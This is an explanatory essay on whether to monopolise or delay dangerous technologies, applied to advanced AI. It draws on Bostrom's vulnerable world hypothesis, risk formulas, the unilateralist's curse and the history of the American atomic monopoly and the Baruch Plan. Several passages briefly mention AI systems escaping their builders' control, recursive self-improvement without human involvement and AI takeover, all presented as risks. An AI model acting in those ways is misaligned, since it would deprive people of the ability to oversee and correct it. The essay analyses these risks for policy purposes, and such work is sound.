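# Monopoly or delay: how to restrict a dangerous technology, and the case of advanced AI

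## What it means to monopolise or to delay a dangerous technology

Monopoly and delay are two ways to restrict a technology that could cause a catastrophe. A monopoly limits the technology to one actor, while a delay keeps it from everyone for a time. Governments have tried both, mostly with weapons, and the choice now applies to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whose own developers have begun to call for limits.

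In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered tools that would let anybody with basic training in biology kill millions of people. Suppose such a tool, a machine that prints DNA to order, is about to go on sale. A government could license one firm to own the machines, and laboratories would send it their orders for screening. (Bostrom suggests something similar, in which a few closely monitored firms would sell DNA synthesis as a service.) Or the government could ban the machines for ten years and use the time to develop vaccines and ways to detect outbreaks early. The licence would let medicine benefit from the machine at once, but the public would have to trust the firm, its staff and anyone with power over them. Nobody would have to trust the firm under a ban, but some patients would die for lack of drugs that the machine would have made possible,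 and a laboratory abroad might build one anyway.

Rivals make the choice harder, as another of Bostrom's examples shows. Suppose the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and that settling the matter would take ten more years of study. They would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and they might have gone ahead to keep Nazi Germany from holding the bomb alone. If they judged a Nazi monopoly to be a tenth as bad as the end of life on Earth, a wait that raised the chance of that monopoly by more than ten percentage points would have been worse than accepting the 1 per cent risk. Even this comparison overstates the benefit of waiting, since a German test would have carried the same risk of igniting the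 atmosphere.

### Advanced AI in late 2026

In the argument about AI, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. If alignment fails, the result could be loss of control, a catastrophe in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them.

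Developers make AI systems more capable by using more compute and by improving their algorithms. Compute is the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which achieve the same capability with less compute. Anyone who wants to delay AI has to limit both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, warns that if governments limit only one, capabilities will keep improving through the other.

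As of late 2026, frontier AI systems can do original work at the highest level in at least some fields. In November, Anthropic's AI, Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the result threw mathematics into disarray, and that a spate of hacks, some AI-powered and others suspected to be, raised fears for critical infrastructure. Progress has also sped up. Epoch AI, a research group, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before.

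On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build stronger models without human involvement. Hours later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people.

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) distinguishes between the risks of misuse, in which people use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and other weapons, loss of control, and the concentration of power among a few humans. A monopoly reduces the number of people who could misuse the technology but gives more power to those who still have it. A delay gives researchers time to work on alignment but does little by itself to affect who ends up in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated access nor wide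 diffusion is automatically safe, and that the result depends on whether others can contest the holders' decisions and hold them to account.

### Kinds of monopoly and kinds of delay

Monopoly here means that only one company, state or joint body holds the most capable version of a technology. Others may own weaker versions, and the holder may sell access to its own, as the DNA firm would. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which almost all global power ends up with one country, company or even person. Who holds the monopoly matters a good deal, because a government can in principle break up a company, but no higher authority can do the same to a state.

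An alliance could also be the holder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and private firms, and explains how it could absorb its competitors without any law against private development. Chip makers would sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps at some point only to the partnership. The proposal is frank about the effect, which would be to go from perhaps four frontier projects to perhaps one. Opinion on such mergers divides: *Should there be just one western AGI project* comes down tentatively against them because of the power they would concentrate. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of a human mind.)

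An international body could also hold a monopoly on the technology if many states pooled their work in one laboratory. A body that only inspects or licenses has no monopoly, even though it can decide whether others may proceed. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on AI risk in a personal capacity, points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any.

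Delay means any postponement of a technology's development or use. The mildest kind is pacing, which slows the rate of improvement without stopping it. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. From now on it will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Landymore reports.

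A pause goes further and halts work beyond a stated level of capability, usually until developers meet some condition. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, want AI companies to agree on such levels and to have safeguards ready before each step up. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, proposed much stricter conditions in October 2025. Its statement, quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

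An indefinite ban has no condition that would end it. One example is the 1995 United Nations protocol against blinding laser weapons, which has largely held, according to Anders Sandberg in *Differential Technology Development*. In practice, a pause can be hard to distinguish from a ban. The Institute's condition for ending its prohibition doesn't specify how to test whether it has been met or who would judge, so the prohibition could last indefinitely without anyone having decided that it should. Carlsmith argues instead that the people who run a delay should also plan how to approve the next stage of development and keep weighing the downsides of waiting longer.

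### The four combinations

A monopoly settles who holds a technology, and a delay settles when anyone does. A government can therefore choose either, both or neither.

If no one monopolises or delays a dangerous technology, the result is an open race. AI in 2026 is a clear example, as rival companies are training ever stronger models and waits of a few weeks do not end the race.

The atomic bomb is an example of monopoly without delay. The United States built it as fast as it could and was the only country to have it for four years. Some people want the same for superintelligence, because the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, an edge large enough to defeat or dominate everyone else. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence does offer such an edge, this is a reason not to race for it, because a race would make war between great powers,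 loss of control and the undermining of liberal democracy more likely.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would delay dangerous AI without giving any country a monopoly on it. Development would halt before anyone had trained a dangerous system, and no single country would continue in the meantime. The proposal sets its limits low because nobody can reliably predict at what point AI systems become dangerous.

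Combining monopoly and delay would mean, in the DNA case, that one licensed laboratory studies the machine for ten years while nobody, including that laboratory, sells what it can make. For AI, Carlsmith discusses a strategy that Amodei set out in 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips and block its adversaries' access to them, giving it a clear advantage, including a military one. Carlsmith notes that the coalition could use the same position to make everyone slow down, though Amodei was not writing mainly about safety.

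### How a monopoly and a delay affect each other

A company that is ten months ahead of the next developer can spend up to ten months on safety work and still be first. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A monopolist, with no rival close behind, has the most time for this. But when everyone races to get a lead, nobody may get a long one. A developer with a lead also doesn't have to use it to slow down. Many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger that Germany would get the bomb first, but Bostrom recalls that they carried on after Germany's defeat.

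If the leader waits alone for longer than its lead allows, others catch up and its monopoly ends. Carlsmith starts from a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader stands still, a follower with a tenth of its compute catches up once methods have become ten times more efficient. That takes about 3.3 halvings (log₂ 10), or 27 months. A follower with a hundredth of the compute needs about 6.6 halvings, or 53 months. The estimate has a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months per halving, so the follower with a tenth of the compute could need between 17 and 47 months. Progress might slow if a pause left fewer people and chips at work on new methods, or speed up as AI takes over more of the research. The follower might also buy more chips, which the calculation ignores.

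The developer that catches up may also be less careful. Bostrom observes that a cautious first actor helps only if many incautious ones don't follow with the same technology. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, makes the point in national terms when it objects that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

A delay that binds everybody avoids the problem of catching up, but somebody has to enforce it. An enforcer able to stop the United States or China would be very powerful, so a delay that states adopt partly to prevent a monopoly could create one.

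### Why a delay is seldom permanent

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectured that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually acquire "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". If this technological completion conjecture is true, no delay can last for ever while science continues, although people might still not use the capabilities they acquire.

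The reasoning is that knowledge advances in many fields at once. A government can cut off support for one line of research, but instruments and general understanding keep improving elsewhere. Eventually these improvements open an indirect route to the same capability or make the direct route very easy. If this is right, banning a single technology does little more than delay it. To avoid the conjecture's conclusion altogether, humanity would have to stop inventing things, which Bostrom considers a catastrophe in itself.

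Bostrom allowed that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach however long people tried, or people might never develop it even though research continued. History gives the second possibility some support. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many technologies that states and inventors delayed or abandoned. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody thought of it. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they undertook or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas suspects that the true record of restraint is longer, because people forget the weapons that nobody built.

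The list is a weak refutation of the conjecture. The shuttle did arrive, and one country's decision to give up its bomb programme did not remove the bomb from the world. Teller's bomb is a better counterexample, though a few decades is a short test of a claim about the whole future. The list is still encouraging for policymakers who want a delay of ten or fifty years, because such a delay is possible even if the conjecture is true.

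The economist Matt Clancy gives a theoretical reason to expect gaps in what gets invented. New technologies are largely combinations of older ones, so the number of possible technologies is enormous, and inventors explore them haphazardly and crowd into whatever got an early start. Clancy acknowledges that the argument is limited because the useful part of that space may be small. Sandberg grants that nobody will ever build every possible machine, but finds the point uninteresting. Sandberg cares about whether a civilisation can get a capability once somebody wants it, perhaps just one person or a small group.

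In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković proposes leaving gaps in technological development on purpose. Researchers would map the possible technologies in advance, and governments could then choose not to develop the dangerous ones. A good map would help governments do this, but it would also show everyone else where to find the dangerous technologies.

AI looks harder to leave alone than most of the technologies on Maas's list. Several of those offered only distant and uncertain benefits, or were controlled by a single institution that could cancel them. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas finds these features weak or absent in AI. Sandberg, who reviewed a wide range of past bans and found none fully effective, concludes that they work best when the technology needs large, costly and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority decides.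 Data centres meet the first condition, but demand for AI is enormous and improved algorithms are easy to copy. Encryption software was also easy to copy, and the United States largely failed to contain it with export controls in the 1990s.

Even a temporary delay can change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics. The corresponding hope for AI is that reliable alignment methods will arrive before superintelligence.

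## Whether the danger falls with fewer holders or with more time

A monopoly reduces the number of people who could cause a catastrophe, while a delay shortens the time in which anyone could cause one. Which helps more depends on how the catastrophe would happen.

One danger is that any one of many holders could misuse the technology. If thousands of laboratories own a machine that can print a deadly virus, a single murderous employee could use it to start an outbreak. Having fewer holders greatly reduces this danger because fewer people could carry out an attack. Waiting doesn't make murderers rarer, so more time helps only if people use it to develop defences such as vaccines.

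Another danger is an accident that any builder could cause. Some accidents, such as laboratory leaks, can happen at any site in any year, so having fewer sites reduces their number. Other accidents could result from building the technology at all. If the first atomic test had ignited the atmosphere, the number of countries with bomb programmes would not have mattered. Only more time reduces this second kind of danger, and only if researchers use it to find the flaw.

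In a race, developers may cut corners on safety because they fear a rival will finish first. A monopolist has no rival to fear, although the contest to become the monopolist may itself be a race. A delay also removes the reason to hurry if it binds everyone.

A holder may abuse the technology. Having fewer holders makes this danger worse, because nobody else has the means to resist. More time gives governments a chance to set up checks on whoever will hold the technology, though it does not remove the danger.

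### A calculation with many holders

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a formula for the danger from many holders. Let N be the number of holders and p the chance that any one of them causes the catastrophe in a given year. Each holder gets through a year safely with probability 1 − p. If the holders act independently, all of them get through T years with probability (1 − p)^(NT), so the chance of a catastrophe is

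1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

Suppose that p, the yearly risk from each holder, is 0.5 per cent and the period is ten years. With 20 holders the total risk is about 63 per cent, and with one it is about 5 per cent. If the 20 holders start five years late, the risk is 39 per cent, or 22 per cent if people use the delay to halve p. These inputs are only illustrative, since nobody has measured p for a technology that could end a civilisation. The formula multiplies the number of holders by the number of years, so halving either one lowers the risk by the same amount. The monopoly lowers the risk more in this example because it divides the number of holders by 20, while the delay only halves the number of years.

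But the single holder may abuse its position. If the chance that it does so during the period is a, and abuse is assumed to be as bad as the catastrophe, the monopoly ends well with probability 0.951 × (1 − a). Twenty holders get through the ten years safely with probability 0.367, which equals the monopoly's probability when a is about 61 per cent. If abuse is more likely than that, even 20 holders with no delay are a better choice than the monopoly. The table gives the same threshold for each alternative over ten and twenty years.

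| Alternative to one holder | Risk of catastrophe over 10 years | Chance of abuse at which the monopoly loses, over 10 years | The same, over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 holders, no delay | 63% | 61% | 85% |
| 20 holders, five years late | 39% | 36% | 75% |
| 20 holders, five years late, p halved | 22% | 18% | 48% |

A longer period favours the monopoly, because the delay happens only once, while the 20 holders run their risks every year after it. But the monopolist would also have more years to abuse its power, so the risk of abuse, a, would probably rise.

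The results change if failures are correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that p is 1 per cent for every holder and an even chance that it is zero for every holder. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but the ten-year risk from 20 holders falls from 63 to 43 per cent, because half the time none of them is dangerous. The risk from one holder hardly changes, so at a 40 per cent chance of abuse the monopoly is now worse than 20 holders with no delay. In the extreme case, all the holders run copies of one flawed system and fail together, so 20 holders are no more dangerous than one, and any chance of abuse makes the monopoly the worse choice. Sotos points out that known differences between holders have the opposite effect, because if a single holder is bent on destruction, the care of the others makes no difference.

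The formula also fails if a single accident by the first builder could kill everyone. Suppose the first builder has a one-off 10 per cent chance of causing such an accident, and a delay would halve it. The number of holders doesn't affect this risk. If this is the only danger, the delay is safer than a monopoly, even one whose holder would never abuse its power. If this risk comes on top of the yearly risks, the 18 per cent threshold in the table falls to 14 per cent.

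The real N could be far from 20. Sotos puts it at about two for nuclear weapons (the leaders of the United States and Russia) and roughly 180,000 for some future biological technique, based on the number of people who published at least five papers on genetic methods between 2008 and 2015. With that many holders, civilisation would have an even chance of surviving a century only if each holder's yearly chance of ending it were about 1 in 26 million. A five-year delay would do little by itself against such a threat.

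### The unilateralist's curse

Many holders can be dangerous even when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who could each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to take the step only if it would do more good than harm. Each estimates the step's net value with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative, nobody should act, but any agent who overestimates it by enough will.

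Suppose that an action's true value is −1, and that each agent estimates it with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An agent who acts whenever the estimate is positive will act wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents and 97 per cent with 20. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one to do it. Thomas Austin, a grazier, reportedly thought that a few could do little harm, but their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

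Leaving the decision to one agent removes the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that lets only the tallest agent decide, which removes the group's bias towards action but not that agent's own errors. A sole holder would likewise still go wrong 16 per cent of the time in the example. A majority vote among five agents would go wrong only about 3 per cent of the time and needs no monopoly, although all five have to respect the result.

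More time can also help. If the agents used a delay to halve the spread of their errors, the chance that one of 20 acts wrongly would fall from 97 to 37 per cent. But a delay has the same problem if any one party can break it by going ahead. The curse also works in reverse where any one party can block a step, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If ending a delay required everyone's consent, the most pessimistic party would decide how long it lasted.

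One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action in general. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm over history, perhaps because people used to defer too much to authority, but they suspect that scientists now defer much less. Even if dissent was useful in the past, that is weak evidence about actions that nobody could undo.

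### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make civilisation's devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even crimes that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output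 that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

The paper describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes":** almost anyone can cause mass destruction, for example with a nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike":** a few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating technology, as two superpowers would if whichever struck first could disarm the other.
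- **Type 2b, "worse global warming":** a great many people each gain from doing a little harm, and the total is devastating.
- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets":** a technology carries a hidden risk, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet.

Reducing the number of holders is the natural remedy for Type 1. In Type 2a there are already few holders. Leaving only one would end the standoff, but so would an agreement both sides could trust. A monopoly does little about Type 2b unless the holder can impose rules on everyone else. For Type 0 the remedy is time, but Bostrom defines this type so that even well-coordinated people would go ahead, wrongly believing that the benefits outweigh the risks. A delay would therefore help only if it produced new knowledge.

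Bostrom thinks that removing some of the dangerous people is not enough for Type 1. Halving the number who would destroy civilisation might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a thousand, how many attackers it would take. He therefore considers two general remedies, extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance over them. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI searches the recordings for signs of an attack, and officers intervene. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. For global governance, one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would in theory be enough. A general defence against too many holders could thus require something close to a monopoly of power.

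Bostrom acknowledges that such a surveillance system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never give way to a better one. He does not settle whether the protection is worth these risks, but he argues that waiting for clear evidence of a black ball may be too late, since surveillance takes years to build and there might be only days of warning. Governments could build the system and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and grants that it carries its own risk.

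In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that nobody has produced data showing that small groups can do more damage than they once could. He also thinks that extreme cases make bad policy and that Bostrom should have looked for new dangers of strong government as well as new benefits. The lack of a trend is a fair point against claims that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because a black ball would be a sudden break with the past.

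*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but with 180,000 capable people even very rare intentions matter. Surveillance might also make these intentions more common. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism creates many of the people who would destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence for the size of such an effect, but if the effect is real, the Panopticon would raise p even while it was being used to catch people who act on such intentions.

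### Racing against misuse, waiting against accidents

Fear of misuse can give an AI developer reason to hurry, while fear of accidents gives it reason to slow down. simeon_c (2023), in *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns*, considers a laboratory that worries mainly about misuse and believes it is more ethical than its rivals. Such a laboratory has reason to build AGI before a less ethical rival does. It may also want to hurry because weaker AI could help many people make biological weapons before anyone has a system able to stop them. Because users find ways around a model's safeguards, the laboratory should release as little as possible while advancing quickly in private.

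A laboratory that worries mainly about accidents has reason to wait. Racing leaves little time to understand what happens inside a model, and it encourages developers to patch problems with whatever fix takes the least effort. Restricting access can prevent misuse by outsiders, but not accidents caused by the people who build the system. simeon_c adds that most other measures, including audits, licences and controls on compute, help against both misuse and accidents, so the conflict is mainly about speed.

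The case for racing also depends on the assumption that rivals will continue even if one laboratory stops. If a delay bound rivals too, a laboratory that feared misuse could accept it, because no worse actor would develop the technology first. Rivals might not comply, but that is a separate problem.

In the comments on simeon_c's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano explains why warnings of accidents may not stop a race. A developer might think that each percentage point it adds to its share of the future by going faster raises the risk of doom by 0.03 percentage points. If it considers a rival's success even a tenth as bad as doom, it will judge the gain from racing to be about three times the loss. But the public also bears the risk, and Christiano argues that a 10 per cent chance of AI takeover is plainly unacceptable to society, and that even a 1 per cent chance would need wide public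 consent.

### Concentrated power or wide distribution

Some weapons may favour attackers so heavily that nobody can afford a defence. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that advanced AI will make such weapons cheap to invent, and that better algorithms will keep making the AI cheaper. Defenders would have to guard against every possible weapon, while an attacker could choose the weakest point or, for instance, release two pandemics at once. The essay therefore argues that a central authority must get the technology first and stop everyone else from using it dangerously. It concludes that this would "probably" be acceptable, since AI would create so much wealth that rulers who were even slightly generous could give everybody a good life.

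A reply to the essay objects that powerful people also like to dominate others, often more than they like to help them. It attributes democracy to firearms, which made the masses politically dangerous by letting a peasant kill a knight. It therefore favours cheap weapons that give attackers the advantage, because they deter oppressors. The reply is stronger on rulers' motives than on weapons, because an engineered plague would threaten the whole world, unlike a gun, and would kill the people it was supposed to protect.

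*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) compares advanced AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. It suggests that rulers behave badly largely because rivals threaten them, and that one person with secure power would improve over time. It guesses that a monopoly has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a very bad outcome, which would rank it above every alternative in the table. No ruler has ever held such power, so the guess can't be checked against history.

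The data scientist Jeremy Howard argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) for distributing AI models widely, against proposals to license them. He argues that people with full access to a powerful model would have an enormous advantage over those who could use only a restricted service. Everyone who wanted power would then try to join the few who had access or to steal the model, which is easy to copy because it is only a set of numbers. Keeping it from them would require surveillance of the world's computers. Howard would instead publish the models, so that far more people can look for threats and build defences, and regulate dangerous uses. For example, if criminals could use a DNA printer to make a pathogen, securing the printers would take less work than policing every computer.

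Howard's argument depends on the claim that a model cannot do harm until somebody uses it. This may be right about misuse, but it leaves out accidents during development, such as a system escaping its builders' control in testing. Most people would use open models for good, as Howard says, but in the many-holders formula a single person who does not is enough to cause harm.

Better defences could change that, because N counts only the people who could succeed in causing a catastrophe. Sotos notes that defensive technology lowers this number without taking anything away from anyone. Similarly, the physicist Michael Nielsen observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that whether a pathogen can start a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. Defence is therefore the main hope for those who want neither a monopoly nor a Panopticon, and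 a delay would give them time to prepare it. But Nielsen warns that markets supply too little safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, and he suggests a tax on the dangers that AI creates. Wide distribution would also require a defence against every cheap weapon that AI makes possible, since a single weapon without one would be enough to bring back the case for fewer holders.

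## What happened when atomic weapons and risky biology were restricted

Governments and scientists have tried both limiting who holds a dangerous technology and delaying it, so there is some history to check the arguments against. During its four years as the only country with the atomic bomb, the United States offered, on conditions, to hand its monopoly to an international body. Biologists have several times postponed experiments that worried them. These cases are too few for statistics, but for each one we can ask who held the power, how long the restriction lasted, what ended it and how people used the time.

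### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. British and Canadian scientists had helped to build the American bomb, and their governments hoped to keep sharing the work. Congress prevented this in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act. Andrew Brown recounts that an early version of the bill offered the prospect of exchanging some scientific information with other countries. Under the version President Truman signed, anyone who passed on "restricted data", including civilian information, could face execution.

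Britain responded by building its own bomb. *What's the Context?* (2022), by the British government's historians, describes how a handful of ministers made the decision in January 1947, at the only meeting their committee ever held. The ministers in charge of spending were not there, because the country could not afford the project. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, reportedly wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The McMahon Act wasn't the only cause, since British officials had begun planning for plutonium in September 1945. But it left Britain without a share in the American weapon when NATO, and any American promise of protection, were still more than two years away. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952.

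The monopoly was also weaker than it looked. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the period for lessons about AI, reports that the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and had trouble assembling and delivering them. The Truman administration hoped the bomb would give it leverage over the Soviet Union, but James Byrnes, the secretary of state, found that it did not help in negotiations. By December 1945 he had come to support a plan for international control.

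American officials badly misjudged how long their atomic monopoly would last. In September 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and the first Soviet test came almost five years later. But a later war plan, code-named Pincher, assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to build a bomb. Many policymakers were so sure of their lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

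Scientists kept explaining that the basic physics of the bomb was public and that the hard part was industrial, but many people still thought the bomb depended on a single "atomic secret". Spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave Moscow some of what was not public. The American government released more in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history of the project. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project and was usually obsessed with secrecy, supported publication. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation.

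A leader can use its lead for safety work only if it knows how long that lead is, and the Pincher planners were wrong by seven years.

### A plan for an international monopoly

While it was the only country with the bomb, the United States also discussed giving it up. Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired a committee on international control. Its consultants included David Lilienthal, who had run a public power agency, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They finished *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March.

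*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concludes that a bare promise not to use atomic weapons would be worthless. Inspection alone could not make the promise reliable, because nations that ran the dangerous plants would compete with one another in ways inspectors could not police. The report therefore proposes taking the dangerous work away from nations. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control all uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run power reactors under licence.

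This was a monopoly held by a joint body. It had a practical advantage over inspection, because any uranium mine outside the Authority would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have clear warning and plants of their own. The consultants wrongly believed that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb.

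*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* fixes only part of the order in which all this would happen:

1. The United States would reveal enough theory for other countries to discuss the plan.
2. The countries would ratify a charter, which would create the Authority.
3. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them.
4. The United States would hand over its plants, its weapons laboratory and its bombs, on a schedule still to be negotiated.

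The consultants told their American readers that the monopoly would disappear within five to twenty years anyway, and that the plan would only speed this up. They added that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still be ahead because the plants would be on its territory. This advantage reassured Washington but made the plan unattractive to Moscow.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Historians disagree about how much Baruch changed it. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* finds one major change, the addition of definite penalties that no country could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe find several, saying that Baruch also left mining and refining to private industry and insisted on a survey of Soviet resources before the Americans gave up anything comparable.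 They call the survey requirement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what it wanted and then withdraw.

The open argument was about the other veto, the power of each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to block its decisions. Baruch wanted to remove that power in atomic matters. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the dispute was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the rest would be free to go to war with it whatever the Council's rules were. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was vital, which made it hard to compromise.

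### The Soviet counterproposal and why control failed

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. States would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Measures to check compliance would come only after the ban.

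The two sides therefore wanted controls and disarmament in opposite orders. The Americans would not reduce their stockpile until controls were working. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, reports that the Soviets thought no negotiation could be fair while one side could use its bombs as a threat. Either order required one country to give up its main asset first, which was the bombs for the United States and secrecy for the Soviet Union. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to show both at once. A survey would also have revealed targets for American bombers.

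When the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946, ten members supported them, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe think international control faced so many obstacles that removing any one would not have saved it. Openness conflicted with security, because any inspection thorough enough to satisfy American officials would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their country's survival. Support in Washington was also shallow, and by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Shane Maddock, one of the historians they cite, suspects that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda from the start.

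Others put more weight on Stalin, who had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Department of Energy's history holds that the Soviets never meant to negotiate seriously. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows slightly more flexibility, as Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies in November 1946. But the paper cautions that this does not prove he wanted an agreement, since a reasonable-sounding alternative would also have helped to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would not have given up a Soviet bomb.

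The case against Stalin seems strong, so a fairer plan than Baruch's would probably have failed too. But control may have been possible under another Soviet leader. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

### The argument for threatening war

The United States could have tried to keep its monopoly by force if the Soviet Union would not accept control. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured this. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum to Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or the United States would bomb its atomic plants.

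The philosopher Bertrand Russell, famous as a pacifist, made a similar argument. He expected an arms race to end in a war far worse than the last one. He thought that only a world authority with overwhelming force could prevent it, and that the Soviet Union would not submit to one unless it had to. He therefore proposed that an alliance led by the United States invite the Soviet Union to join, and threaten war if it refused. In a 1945 article, he predicted "a period of hesitation followed by acquiescence". If the Soviets did not give way, he wrote, a pretext for war would not be hard to find.

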